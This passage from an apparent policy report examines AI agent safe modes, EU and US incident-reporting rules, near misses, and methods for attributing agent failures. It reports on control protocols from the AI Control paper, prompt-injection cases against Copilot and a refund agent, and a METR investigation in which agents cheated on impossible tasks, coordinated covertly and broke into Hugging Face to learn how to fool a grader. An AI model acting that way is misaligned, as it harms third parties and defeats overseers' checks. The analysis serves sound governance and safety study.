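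| Handover to staff | Pass on the unfinished task with a summary | Staff may be absent or out of practice |

Read-only access is probably the best default safe mode, because it prevents most lasting damage and leaves the agent partly useful. But an agent that can open any web page can still leak data. For example, it can put a patient's name in the web address it requests, which sends the name to whoever runs the website. A careful read-only mode therefore also restricts where the agent may read.

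Human approval works well for a small number of important actions. If the agent makes 600 changes a day and a receptionist needs 30 seconds to check each one, approving everything takes five hours. Approving only the 60 cancellations takes half an hour. Waymo's confirmation requests are also a form of human approval, and the problem it had in San Francisco could affect any company that switches thousands of agents to approval at the same moment. Whatever causes the switch is likely to affect all the agents at once, while the number of people available to approve their actions will be about the same as the day before.

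An ordinary booking form with fixed rules is much closer than a small language model to the simple controller Sha had in mind for Simplex. Engineers can verify a braking controller mathematically, but nobody has verified a small language model in that sense. The small model is cheaper and less capable than a large one, but the same malicious email might fool both.

Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues tested a related arrangement in *AI Control* (2023). They used GPT-4 as a capable but untrusted model that wrote short programs and tried to get hidden flaws past the checks. GPT-3.5, a weaker model that they treated as trustworthy, rated how suspicious each program looked. In one version it also rewrote the most suspicious ones, and people inspected a limited number. The combinations did substantially better than simple alternatives. This is encouraging evidence for keeping a weaker model in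 reserve, but the tasks were self-contained programming problems, where the weaker model could rewrite a program before anyone ran it. It could not undo an action that an agent had already taken, such as sending a letter.

Handover to staff is the usual last resort, but having someone on the rota isn't enough. Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and alert, and to give the driver at least ten seconds to take over. No comparable rule covers a receptionist who has to take over sixty half-finished appointments. A useful handover would list what the agent has and hasn't changed, and that list should come from the event log rather than from the agent.

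Agents also lack an agreed recovery region. Nobody can calculate how far an agent is from doing something irreversible the way an engineer can calculate a stopping distance. Developers can still create some distance artificially. The hospital could hold the agent's letters in an outbox for 15 minutes before sending them. If a monitor takes 12 minutes to raise an alarm, as OpenAI's alert did in September 2026, the letters can still be deleted. The booking system could also save all sixty changes together or not at all, as banks' databases have long done with transfers, so that stopping halfway leaves the old clinic intact.

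There is no standard yet for how quickly an agent must reach its safe mode, how well the fallback must perform, how long it may last or whether users must be told about it, so each developer decides. Cars at least have the ten-second and 4 m/s² figures, which manufacturers and testers can argue about.

### Backup and fail-safe plans in the AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act is the closest the Act comes to requiring a safe mode. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults that arise inside the system or in its surroundings, particularly when it interacts with people or other systems. The changed arrival form at the hospital is an example of a fault in the surroundings. The article requires technical and organisational measures against both kinds of problem, but backup and fail-safe plans are optional.

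The Act does not define backup plans or fail-safe plans. A backup plan keeps the function going, as a second flight computer does, whereas a fail-safe plan usually stops it. Either would work for a triage tool with trained nurses standing by. But a plan that only switched off an AI system controlling part of an electricity grid could cause the blackout that the operator wanted to avoid. The words "as resilient as possible" probably require the provider to choose a plan that suits the use, but the Act does not specify how to choose it or how quickly it must work.

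The reference to organisational measures may be the more useful part. It could cover the paper list, the rota and the drills, which determine most of the hospital's S. But the hospital controls many of these, while Article 15 is addressed to the company that built the tool. The company can write a fallback plan into its instructions, which the hospital must then follow, but it can't hire the nurses needed to carry out the plan.

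The Act's robustness requirement, Article 15(4), will not apply to many of the agents that need a safe mode. The office assistant isn't high-risk, and the appointments agent probably isn't either, because booking clinic appointments is an administrative task, not triage. Their providers may still build in a fallback because customers ask for one or they fear being sued.

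## Which failures must be reported, to whom and how fast?

Once the nurses are ranking patients from a paper list, the hospital has contained the failure. But nobody outside knows about it yet, including the other hospitals that use the same tool. Reporting laws are meant to spread that information, but each covers only certain companies and kinds of harm. The table compares the main rules in the European Union and the United States.

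| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | No duty to publish | Listed uses from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | No duty to publish | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
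| EU Code of Practice | Model providers that signed it | Serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office | No duty to publish | Voluntary way to meet Article 55 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | No duty to publish | In force since January 2026 |
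| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | No duty to publish | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developer | Much as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | As in California | From January 2027 |
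| White House demand | Any AI company | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately | Those affected and the public | Yes | Announced 9 October 2026, no penalty named |

The fixed deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its systems badly can report it long afterwards without breaking the rule.

Most of the reports also stay with the authority that receives them. *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that EU reports go to different bodies, and that nobody has to combine or publish them. If one company's triage tool fails, another company whose tool has the same weakness may never hear about it.

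### How serious is "serious"?

The AI Act makes "serious harm to a person's health" reportable but doesn't define how severe the harm must be. The Commission tried to clarify this in draft guidance on Article 73, released for comment in September 2025. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's summary, serious harm includes hospital admission or a longer stay, temporary impairment, and any treatment needed to prevent such outcomes. A patient who spent an extra night on a ward because of the triage tool would probably qualify.

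The tool can contribute to the harm indirectly, through a human decision, as long as people were using the system as intended or in a way the provider could reasonably have foreseen. In one of the Commission's examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and staff miss a condition as a result. The software company therefore couldn't avoid reporting by pointing out that a nurse could have overruled the ranking.

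For critical infrastructure, the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The draft's examples include having to rebuild physical equipment, contaminated water, and the loss of essential records. A power cut that engineers end by restarting a substation would not count, however many people lost power. If the provider can't tell within two days whether the damage is reversible, it should send an initial report anyway.

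Property damage counts if it stops the owner from using the property for its purpose, and it should also exceed 5% of the purchase price, which is €2,000 for a €40,000 scanner. This threshold will rarely matter, because a scanner that no longer works has usually lost far more than 5% of its value.

The draft sets a higher threshold for fundamental rights violations, which are reportable only if they are serious and affect many people. A hiring tool that systematically rejects candidates because of their sex would qualify, but a single such rejection would not. The Act's own definition has no such threshold and covers any infringement of the relevant obligations. The Commission probably wanted to spare authorities from handling many individual complaints, but the threshold gives a provider that sees only one case little reason to look for others.

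Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, raise a more basic objection to this part of the definition. To use it as a trigger, a provider must first list every EU obligation that protects fundamental rights, work out what would infringe each one, and find signs of an infringement in its own data. Few software companies could do that within 15 days of a complaint.

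### From the ward to the authority

Suppose the patient is harmed on Monday the 3rd, and a doctor connects the harm to the tool on Wednesday the 5th. Under the draft, the hospital's duty to tell the company "immediately" means within 24 hours, so the company should hear by Thursday the 6th. The company must then report to the authority immediately, and no later than the 21st, or the 16th if the patient has died. If the company doesn't answer the hospital within 24 hours, the hospital takes over the company's duties.

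The authority has seven days after receiving the report to take appropriate measures. If everyone used all the time available, the authority might not act until the 28th, 25 days after the failure. The word "immediately" is meant to prevent this, but companies tend to plan around the maximum number of days.

A single failure can also require several reports. When another EU law imposes an equivalent reporting duty on a listed use of AI, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. If a bank's credit-scoring tool crashes for a day, the bank may have to report this under financial law. If the same tool has been rejecting people because of their neighbourhood, its provider reports that under the AI Act. And if it leaks applicants' data, the bank may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. The Commission's draft form has a field for listing the other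 reports, which should help each authority see which others are involved.

The July 2026 amendments changed who receives reports from some providers. Under a new Article 75(1a), reports go straight to the AI Office when it supervises the system (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The deadlines stayed the same.

### Models without a fixed use

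Article 73 doesn't cover general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable ones to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has published a separate form for these reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

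A company can breach a reporting duty that states no period, though Schwab and colleagues argue that such a duty has no point at which a breach occurs. A provider that waited six months to report a fatal incident would plainly have delayed unduly, and a court could say so. But nobody can say in advance whether two weeks is too long.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can sign to show that they comply, supplies the missing numbers. Signatories send an initial report within:

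- **2 days** for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights;
- **10 days** for a death;
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events and the root cause. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, but Meta has not, so it has to show by other means that it meets Article 55.

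The Code's five-day deadline fits awkwardly with the Act, because the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) doesn't mention cybersecurity. If someone steals a model's weights but hasn't yet used them, the Code sets a deadline for reporting the theft, but the Act's definition gives no obvious reason to report it.

### How California narrowed its definition

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full:

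- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and a death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes a death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, under the conditions in the table below.

The duty applies to every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold for most of the law's other duties. In other respects it is narrower than it was in the bill a few months before passage. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 2025 hearing, sets out the earlier text.

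| | Bill in July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights | Always reportable | Only if someone dies or is injured |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Only if someone dies or is injured |
| Deceiving the developer | Reportable outside a test designed to provoke it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion |
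| Recipient | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |

Only the definition of catastrophic risk became wider. The change on stolen weights is hard to defend. A developer usually discovers a theft long before anyone misuses the model, and it may never learn what the thief did with it. Under the enacted law, the state may hear about the theft only after somebody has been hurt, when it can no longer do much to prevent the harm. (Gomez and colleagues describe this clause as also covering property damage, but the enacted text mentions only death and bodily injury.)

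New York made a similar change. An earlier version of the RAISE Act tied reportable incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition but gives developers 72 hours to report, instead of California's 15 days. Illinois also allows 72 hours. From January 2027, a developer covered by all three laws will in practice have to report within 72 hours, because the three definitions are nearly identical.

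### A federal demand without a statute

The White House went much further on 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government and other websites. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It called the process "not optional" and a national security obligation. Curi and colleagues, who published the statement, note that the administration's approach had until then been voluntary, at least in name.

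The statement has the widest trigger of any rule in the first table because it doesn't define an incident. Read literally, it covers a chatbot that gives a tourist the wrong bus times. It also names no office to receive reports and sets no penalty for failing to report. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but not to any statute that requires disclosure.

The demand probably still matters to companies that depend on the government's goodwill, and one of the task force's co-chairs also heads the Federal Trade Commission. But companies would have to guess what to report, so one that wanted to avoid reporting could easily say it had interpreted the demand differently. Congress could settle the matter by passing a law, but the AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed in June 2026, has not become law.

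### Testing the rules on one break-in

Suppose a developer is testing an agent's hacking ability on a network that is supposed to be closed but has been misconfigured. The agent gets out, breaks into a real company's server, reads some files and stops. Nobody is hurt, and the company spends €3,000 on cleaning up.

| Rule | Must the developer report? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | The agent is not a high-risk system |
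| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code | Unclear | It depends on what the agent read and whether the model is on the market |
| California, SB 53 | Probably not | Nobody was injured, and the agent may not have deceived its developer |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Probably not | The definition is nearly the same |
| White House demand | Yes | The incident involved the company's model |

Whether European law requires a report depends on details that have little to do with how dangerous the agent was. A €3,000 bill is unlikely to count as serious harm to property. But if the files held customers' personal data rather than only product photographs, the break-in may have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before release, so the same break-in by an unreleased model might not have to be reported.

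Commentators disagree even about real cases, where the answer should be easier. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but that future incidents may not be reportable. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the Act may not have required a report that OpenAI had sent by early September. The Commission may yet give its own view. In November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

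In California, the duty to report depends on the clause about deception. An agent that only used a gap in the network deceived nobody, so the clause wouldn't apply. If the agent disguised its traffic to get past the developer's monitor, the clause might apply, and the exception for tests might not help the developer, since a test of hacking isn't designed to provoke deception. The developer would still have to conclude that the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk, a judgement about its own model in which it has an obvious interest.

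The same break-in would probably have been reportable under the July 2025 version of the bill, which covered loss of control that caused property or financial damage and set no minimum amount.

Meanwhile, the company that owns the server may be legally required to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours if it is in the EU and the agent read personal data. It would then be reporting an attack without knowing the cause, while the developer, which has a complete record of what its agent did, might not have to report anything.

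### Twenty other jurisdictions

Reporting duties are scarce outside the EU and the United States. Schwab and colleagues examined AI laws, guidance and strategies in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. For serious incident reporting, they recorded 27 operative provisions and 78 confirmed absences, which are cases where they looked for a rule and established that there was none. One jurisdiction can account for several absences. Eight jurisdictions have no duty to report serious incidents: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

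This is not simply because these governments ignore AI. The United Arab Emirates has 32 provisions in the other areas the researchers studied, such as risk assessment and prohibitions. Australia and the United Kingdom have about 45 provisions each, but only two each on reporting.

Many of the 27 provisions would be hard to enforce. Schwab and colleagues check whether each one specifies a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Nineteen state no consequence, six set a deadline in hours or days, and only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are in the EU AI Act, and the third is a Brazilian rule that requires courts to report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours. Outside the EU, no provision in the sample that is both binding and in force requires AI providers to report serious incidents.

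South Korea's AI law imposes binding obligations on providers of large models but creates no channel for reporting incidents. The only reporting rule is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, under which a firm should tell its supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the wider system has happened or may happen. Hospitals and model developers have no equivalent. In the summer of 2026, the government was consulting on a further notice that might close part of this gap.

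Several countries use existing reporting rules from another field in this way. India, for example, lists AI-assisted exploitation among the events that must be reported to its computer emergency team within six hours under an existing rule. This approach is quick to set up because the regulator already knows the companies and has staff to read the reports. But the rules usually keep their original reporting criteria, so an AI failure that leaks no data, interrupts no service and moves no suspicious money may not meet any of them, even if it injures someone.

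Few jurisdictions require AI-specific incident reports. Mengesha and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that only the EU, California and New York do, but Brazil also requires them under its rule for courts. China has required providers of generative AI services to report illegal content to the government since August 2023, as Wei and Heim note. That duty concerns content that a system generates, however, and would not obviously cover an injury caused by a faulty triage tool.

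### Should near misses count?

Article 73 does not cover near misses. These reveal the same weaknesses as serious incidents, without the injuries, and are much more common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, while 82% caused none. Another estimate is up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

Authorities hesitate to collect near-miss reports because there would be so many of them. Suppose a country has 500 providers, each with two serious incidents a year, and an official spends two hours on each report. The 1,000 reports take 2,000 hours, a little more than one full-time job. If providers also report 82 near misses for every serious incident, the authority needs about 100 more people. At 300 near misses per serious incident, it needs about 375 more. Short forms and automatic sorting would cut these figures considerably,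 but probably not to one or two people.

Near misses are also harder to define in AI than in hospitals. It isn't obvious whether every suspicious command that a monitor blocks should count as one. If so, one developer could send thousands of reports a week, most of them about false alarms. Sidhu and colleagues treat the boundary between an incident and a near miss as an open problem. Wei and Heim warn that vague thresholds let companies avoid their duties. When American rules on reporting safety defects were unclear, some carmakers denied that a defect existed, and one of them later recalled its cars for that defect.

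No jurisdiction that Schwab and colleagues studied imposes a binding duty to report a near miss. The EU's Code of Practice comes fairly close. It defines near misses, but a provider needs to act on one only if it has reasonable grounds to think its safety case for the model no longer holds. Even then, the provider informs the AI Office through an update to its safety documents, not an incident report. Researchers have started to grade governments on this, and the criteria in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include explicit coverage of near misses or early signs of major risks.

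Gomez and colleagues propose a compromise. A short list of events would always be reportable, whether or not anyone had been harmed. The list includes help with biological or chemical weapons, theft of a model's weights and loss of the developer's control. They take the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads. They argue that such a trigger makes sense when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the danger and the eventual damage. Stolen weights fit these conditions well. The break-in in the example would also be reportable if an agent that escapes its test network counts as out of control.

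They tested their full set of criteria, which is meant to decide when an incident needs an international response, on ten incidents. The criteria escalated five, raised a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. One of the discarded incidents was an alleged plot to use ricin, which they themselves label a near miss, so having a near-miss category doesn't guarantee that a system will catch near misses. The test is also modest, because the researchers chose the incidents and applied their own criteria.

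The exercise was more useful for showing how reporting rules handle harm spread across many smaller incidents. At its peak, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Each image might rate only two or three on a five-point severity scale, and reporting each one separately would mean about 160,000 reports a day. EU rules for banks' computer systems deal with this by requiring firms to combine related incidents that have the same cause. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has such a rule.

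Other harms are continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If the existence of such users triggered a duty to report, the duty would always apply. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate instead, as banks do with fraud losses, and reporting abnormal changes. If the number of users stayed the same, a rise from 0.07% to 0.1% would mean more than 200,000 additional people at risk. An abnormal change in the rate is a better trigger for slow harm than any in current AI law, though companies would first have to agree on how to count cases.

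### Compulsory reports or confidential ones?

In the nine American industries that Wei and Heim studied, compulsory reporting generally covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries, and it does produce reports. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in the US medicines regulator's main database are compulsory reports from manufacturers.

Mandatory reporting can also change behaviour. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that when American states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report thefts in which the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw complaints about data breaches fall by 13%. A careless exemption in an AI law could do similar damage, and SB 53's requirement of an injury may be such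 an exemption.

Compulsory reporting works less well for near misses, because people who fear punishment can easily keep quiet about them. Aviation addresses this with a voluntary system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and these have included information about hazards that was not available elsewhere.

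American railways copied this model with little success. NASA runs their system too, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality was evidently not enough without the industry's support. The aviation regulator had involved airlines and staff from the start, and it runs some of its other voluntary programmes with the unions.

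Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines did, because the developers compete fiercely, keep technical details secret and have almost no unions. These are good reasons for caution, but the comparison with rail may be too pessimistic for frontier models, where a scheme would need only a handful of companies to join. Persuading thousands of hospitals, banks and employers that use AI to join would be much harder.

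A government could combine two systems, requiring reports of serious harm and of a short list of dangerous events while a separate body with no power to fine anyone collects reports of near misses in confidence. The US aviation regulator alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff. Reports to India's planned national database of AI incidents would carry no threat of a penalty. When there are many channels, people may not know which to use. The US Coast Guard avoids this with a single contact point that accepts reports of oil spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each one to the right agency.

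Even a well-designed government reporting channel will miss much of what users know. In a European poll of people who had problems with a product, 81% told the shop or service provider and only 10% told an authority. The nurse who notices that breathless patients are at the bottom of the list will probably tell a manager or call the software company's helpline. Under Article 73, the authority hears of the problem only if the hospital or the company recognises that the nurse is describing a serious incident.

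## How is the cause of a failure established?

A company often has to report an incident before it knows the cause. The word "attribution" is also confusing, because people use it for three different questions: which component failed, which action or omission led to the harm, and who is answerable for it.

In the triage case, the scoring software was the component that failed. This led to harm because the hospital did not test the new form with the tool and the company did not make unknown codes raise an error. Who is legally responsible depends on the contract, the instructions supplied with the tool and national law, and a court could take years to decide this even though an engineer might identify the faulty component in an afternoon.

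### Six possible causes of one mistake

In the earlier example, a receptionist asked the appointments agent to cancel one consultant's clinic on the 14th, and it cancelled every clinic that day. Suppose the request had passed through a second agent, which shortens staff messages before forwarding them.

| Possible cause | What may have gone wrong | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It received the consultant's name and ignored it | The exact text the model received |
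| Instructions | The hospital's standing instructions used "clinic" to mean a whole day's appointments | The instructions in force that morning |
| Tool | The booking system applied a command with no name to every consultant | The same command, tried on a copy of the system |
| Permissions | The hospital let the agent cancel any number of appointments without approval | The settings, and who approved them |
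| User | The receptionist dismissed a warning about bulk cancellations | The alarm record |
| Second agent | It left out the consultant's name | The message before and after shortening |

A failure can have several of these causes at once. If the second agent dropped the name, the booking system applied the command to everyone and the receptionist dismissed the warning, then correcting any one of the three would have saved the sixty appointments. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that when a group of agents fails, one run can contain several steps whose correction would have prevented the failure. The hospital still has to choose what to fix, and the easiest fix is probably to make the booking system reject a command with no name, even if the receptionist was the most careless party.

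*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) distinguishes a tool that malfunctions from an agent that picks the wrong tool, gives it the wrong arguments or uses tools in the wrong order. Patients can't tell these failures apart, but the tool's maker has to deal with a malfunction and usually not with the agent's mistakes. An agent may also correctly carry out a dangerous instruction from an authorised user. Someone may then be answerable for the harm even though no component has failed.

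*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups causes by their distance from the harm. *System factors* are lasting features of the agent, such as its training and the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. *Contextual factors* belong to the particular task, such as an ambiguous request or a malicious web page. *Cognitive errors* are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act, and the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. These errors are closest to the harm and result from system and contextual factors, so an investigator who concludes only that "the model misunderstood" has not explained why it did.

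In 2025 researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the software's filters had missed the email, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the attacker's text for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. These two causes would probably need different remedies.

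### What "directly or indirectly" requires

Reporting an incident under the AI Act requires much less certainty about its cause than repairing the system does. The Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred as it did without the malfunction, and a likely causal link is enough for a report.

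Suppose doctors think the patient who waited five hours had a 60% chance of avoiding intensive care with prompt treatment. The delay probably caused the harm, so the company should report it. At 40%, it is less clear whether the company has to report, because the draft uses both "reasonably likely" and "more probable", which are different thresholds. A cautious company would report in either case.

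Such a low threshold suits an early warning system, but it does not settle liability. The hospital's new form and its decision to buy the tool pass the same test as the company's scoring rule, since the harm would not have happened without them either. A court would also consider whether someone had broken a duty or sold a defective product, and it would usually want stronger proof of the causal link.

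However, under the draft, whether a company must report an incident depends partly on who is to blame. The draft excludes incidents that result from users' "wrong, unexpected use" and unexpected errors. A company must therefore judge who caused an incident before it knows whether to report it, and it has an interest in blaming the hospital. A clerk's typing mistake is probably too predictable to count as unexpected, though a company could argue otherwise.

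### Preserving the evidence

Investigators need the system as it was when it failed, which is why Article 73(6) makes a provider notify the authorities before changes that could obscure the cause. The European Commission gives examples of such changes:

- updating software, replacing hardware or changing settings in the components involved;
- overwriting training data or disabling monitoring tools;
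- modifying logs, sensor data or the algorithms that make decisions.

The Act allows these changes as long as the company notifies the authority first, so the triage company could email the authority and install its correction five minutes later. This protects the next patient, but it may destroy the evidence unless the company first copies the whole system, including its settings and, for an agent, its saved notes and the state of its tools. Article 73(6) doesn't mention a copy. It also applies to the provider of the high-risk system, so if that system runs on another company's model, the other company could probably retire the model without telling anyone.

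Ezell and colleagues divide the information that investigators need into activity logs, information about tools, and documentation of the system and access to it. They propose that incident reports include the exact model version and a description of each tool, and that developers keep further material for investigators, including complete logs and records of changes to training. This plan can fail if companies delete the records too soon. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing.

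Once the evidence is secure, investigators can build a timeline from the records of every system involved. Those systems' clocks may differ, and a difference of a few seconds can change the conclusion. For example, if the receptionist dismissed the warning after the booking system had cancelled the clinics, the dismissal did not cause the cancellations.

### Running the case again

An event that precedes a failure may have nothing to do with it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from a set of agent-safety tests. Of the classified successful attacks, 84.9% reached the agent through responses from online services, but 84.6% of all classified test cases used that route. The first figure therefore mostly reflects how the designers built the tests rather than how dangerous the route is.

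Asking an AI model to read the transcript and name the faulty step is quick but unreliable. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best AI judge picked the right step only about 14% of the time. The alternative is a *counterfactual rerun*, in which investigators restore the system to an earlier point, change one factor and see whether it still fails.

In Shah's example, a customer-service agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The agent had already made the decision before the step that issued the refund. Shah's software reruns the case many times from each step. Reruns from the first step sometimes avoid the refund, but only because the agent also gets to make the later decision again. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which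 letting the agent choose again still clearly changes the outcome, in this case the decision to refund.

The number of reruns matters because models can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the hospital's engineers restore the appointments agent and run the shortened message 100 times. The agent cancels the whole day in 30 runs, and in the other 70 it asks which consultant the receptionist meant. They then replace the shortened message with the receptionist's original words, and the agent cancels the whole day in 4 of 100 runs.

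- Share of failures that might have happened anyway: at most 4 ÷ 30 ≈ 13%.
- Chance that the shortened message was necessary for this failure: at least 26 ÷ 30 ≈ 87%.

If the engineers had rerun the original case only once, they would have had a 70% chance of seeing no failure and concluding that they couldn't reproduce the fault. A single rerun with one change is worse, because it can point to the wrong cause. If they had changed only the receptionist's name, the agent would still have behaved properly 70% of the time, and the name would have looked like the cause. Ten runs of each version give better but still weak evidence. Even if the change made no difference, a result of three failures against none would occur by chance about one time in ten.

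Reruns that change one factor at a time also mislead when causes combine. If a failure needs two faults, correcting either one prevents it, so each appears 100% responsible, for a total of 200%. If either fault would have been enough alone, correcting just one doesn't prevent the failure, so neither appears responsible. Shah uses the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that averages each step's effect over all the combinations of other steps. In an artificial case where two steps had to fail together, it gave them 0.44 and 0.45 and a third, irrelevant step roughly zero. Shah tested the method only on artificial cases. Even if it works on real agents, a causal share of 45% doesn't mean that someone owes 45% of the compensation.

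Rerunning a failure from a saved state is reliable only if the restored copy matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a test environment at 24 points and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the software's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original. No AI model took part in this test, and the differences never changed the final score, so it is unclear how much such errors would affect a real investigation.

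It may be impossible to replay a failure exactly with a commercial model. Shah notes that the same request can produce different answers, even at the settings meant to prevent this, because the provider's computers process it alongside other customers' requests. If the provider has updated the model since the incident, a successful rerun shows that the new version handles the case, but not why the old one failed.

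Engineers can also change more than they intended. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models explicitly corrected a wrong statement 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from someone else than when the same words appeared to come from their own reasoning. If the hospital's engineers paste the second agent's message into the rerun as though the receptionist had typed it, they may be testing a different case.

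Investigators should therefore state how sure they are of each cause. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification scheme that labels every technical cause "known" or "potential". In the hospital, the booking system's handling of a missing name would be a known cause if the same command failed every time. The claim that the model had misread the request might remain a potential cause indefinitely.

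### METR and the Hugging Face break-in

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside investigation of an agent incident so far. It covers the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test of their hacking ability. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

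OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for each other on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The investigators also interviewed nine researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the internal prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

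The investigators got considerably better evidence from their return visits. OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts, about 285 of them, by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators could learn little from them about agents that took no part in it. By the third visit they had a much broader set, selected because the agents had used the message board. They learned only then that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent.

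METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The trouble began with the test, whose designers estimated that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another and pooled their work. They had a way to produce the right answers within hours, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check, but the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it.

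The agents divided up the work themselves. While it was active, one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Other agents recruited volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteers' chances of passing. One agent found exposed login details, and another later directed much of the attack. But identifying a ringleader explains little, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model and another copy might well have taken its place. The impossible tasks and the shared channel are more useful explanations, because OpenAI could change both.

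METR's findings are not equally secure.

| Finding | Evidence | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
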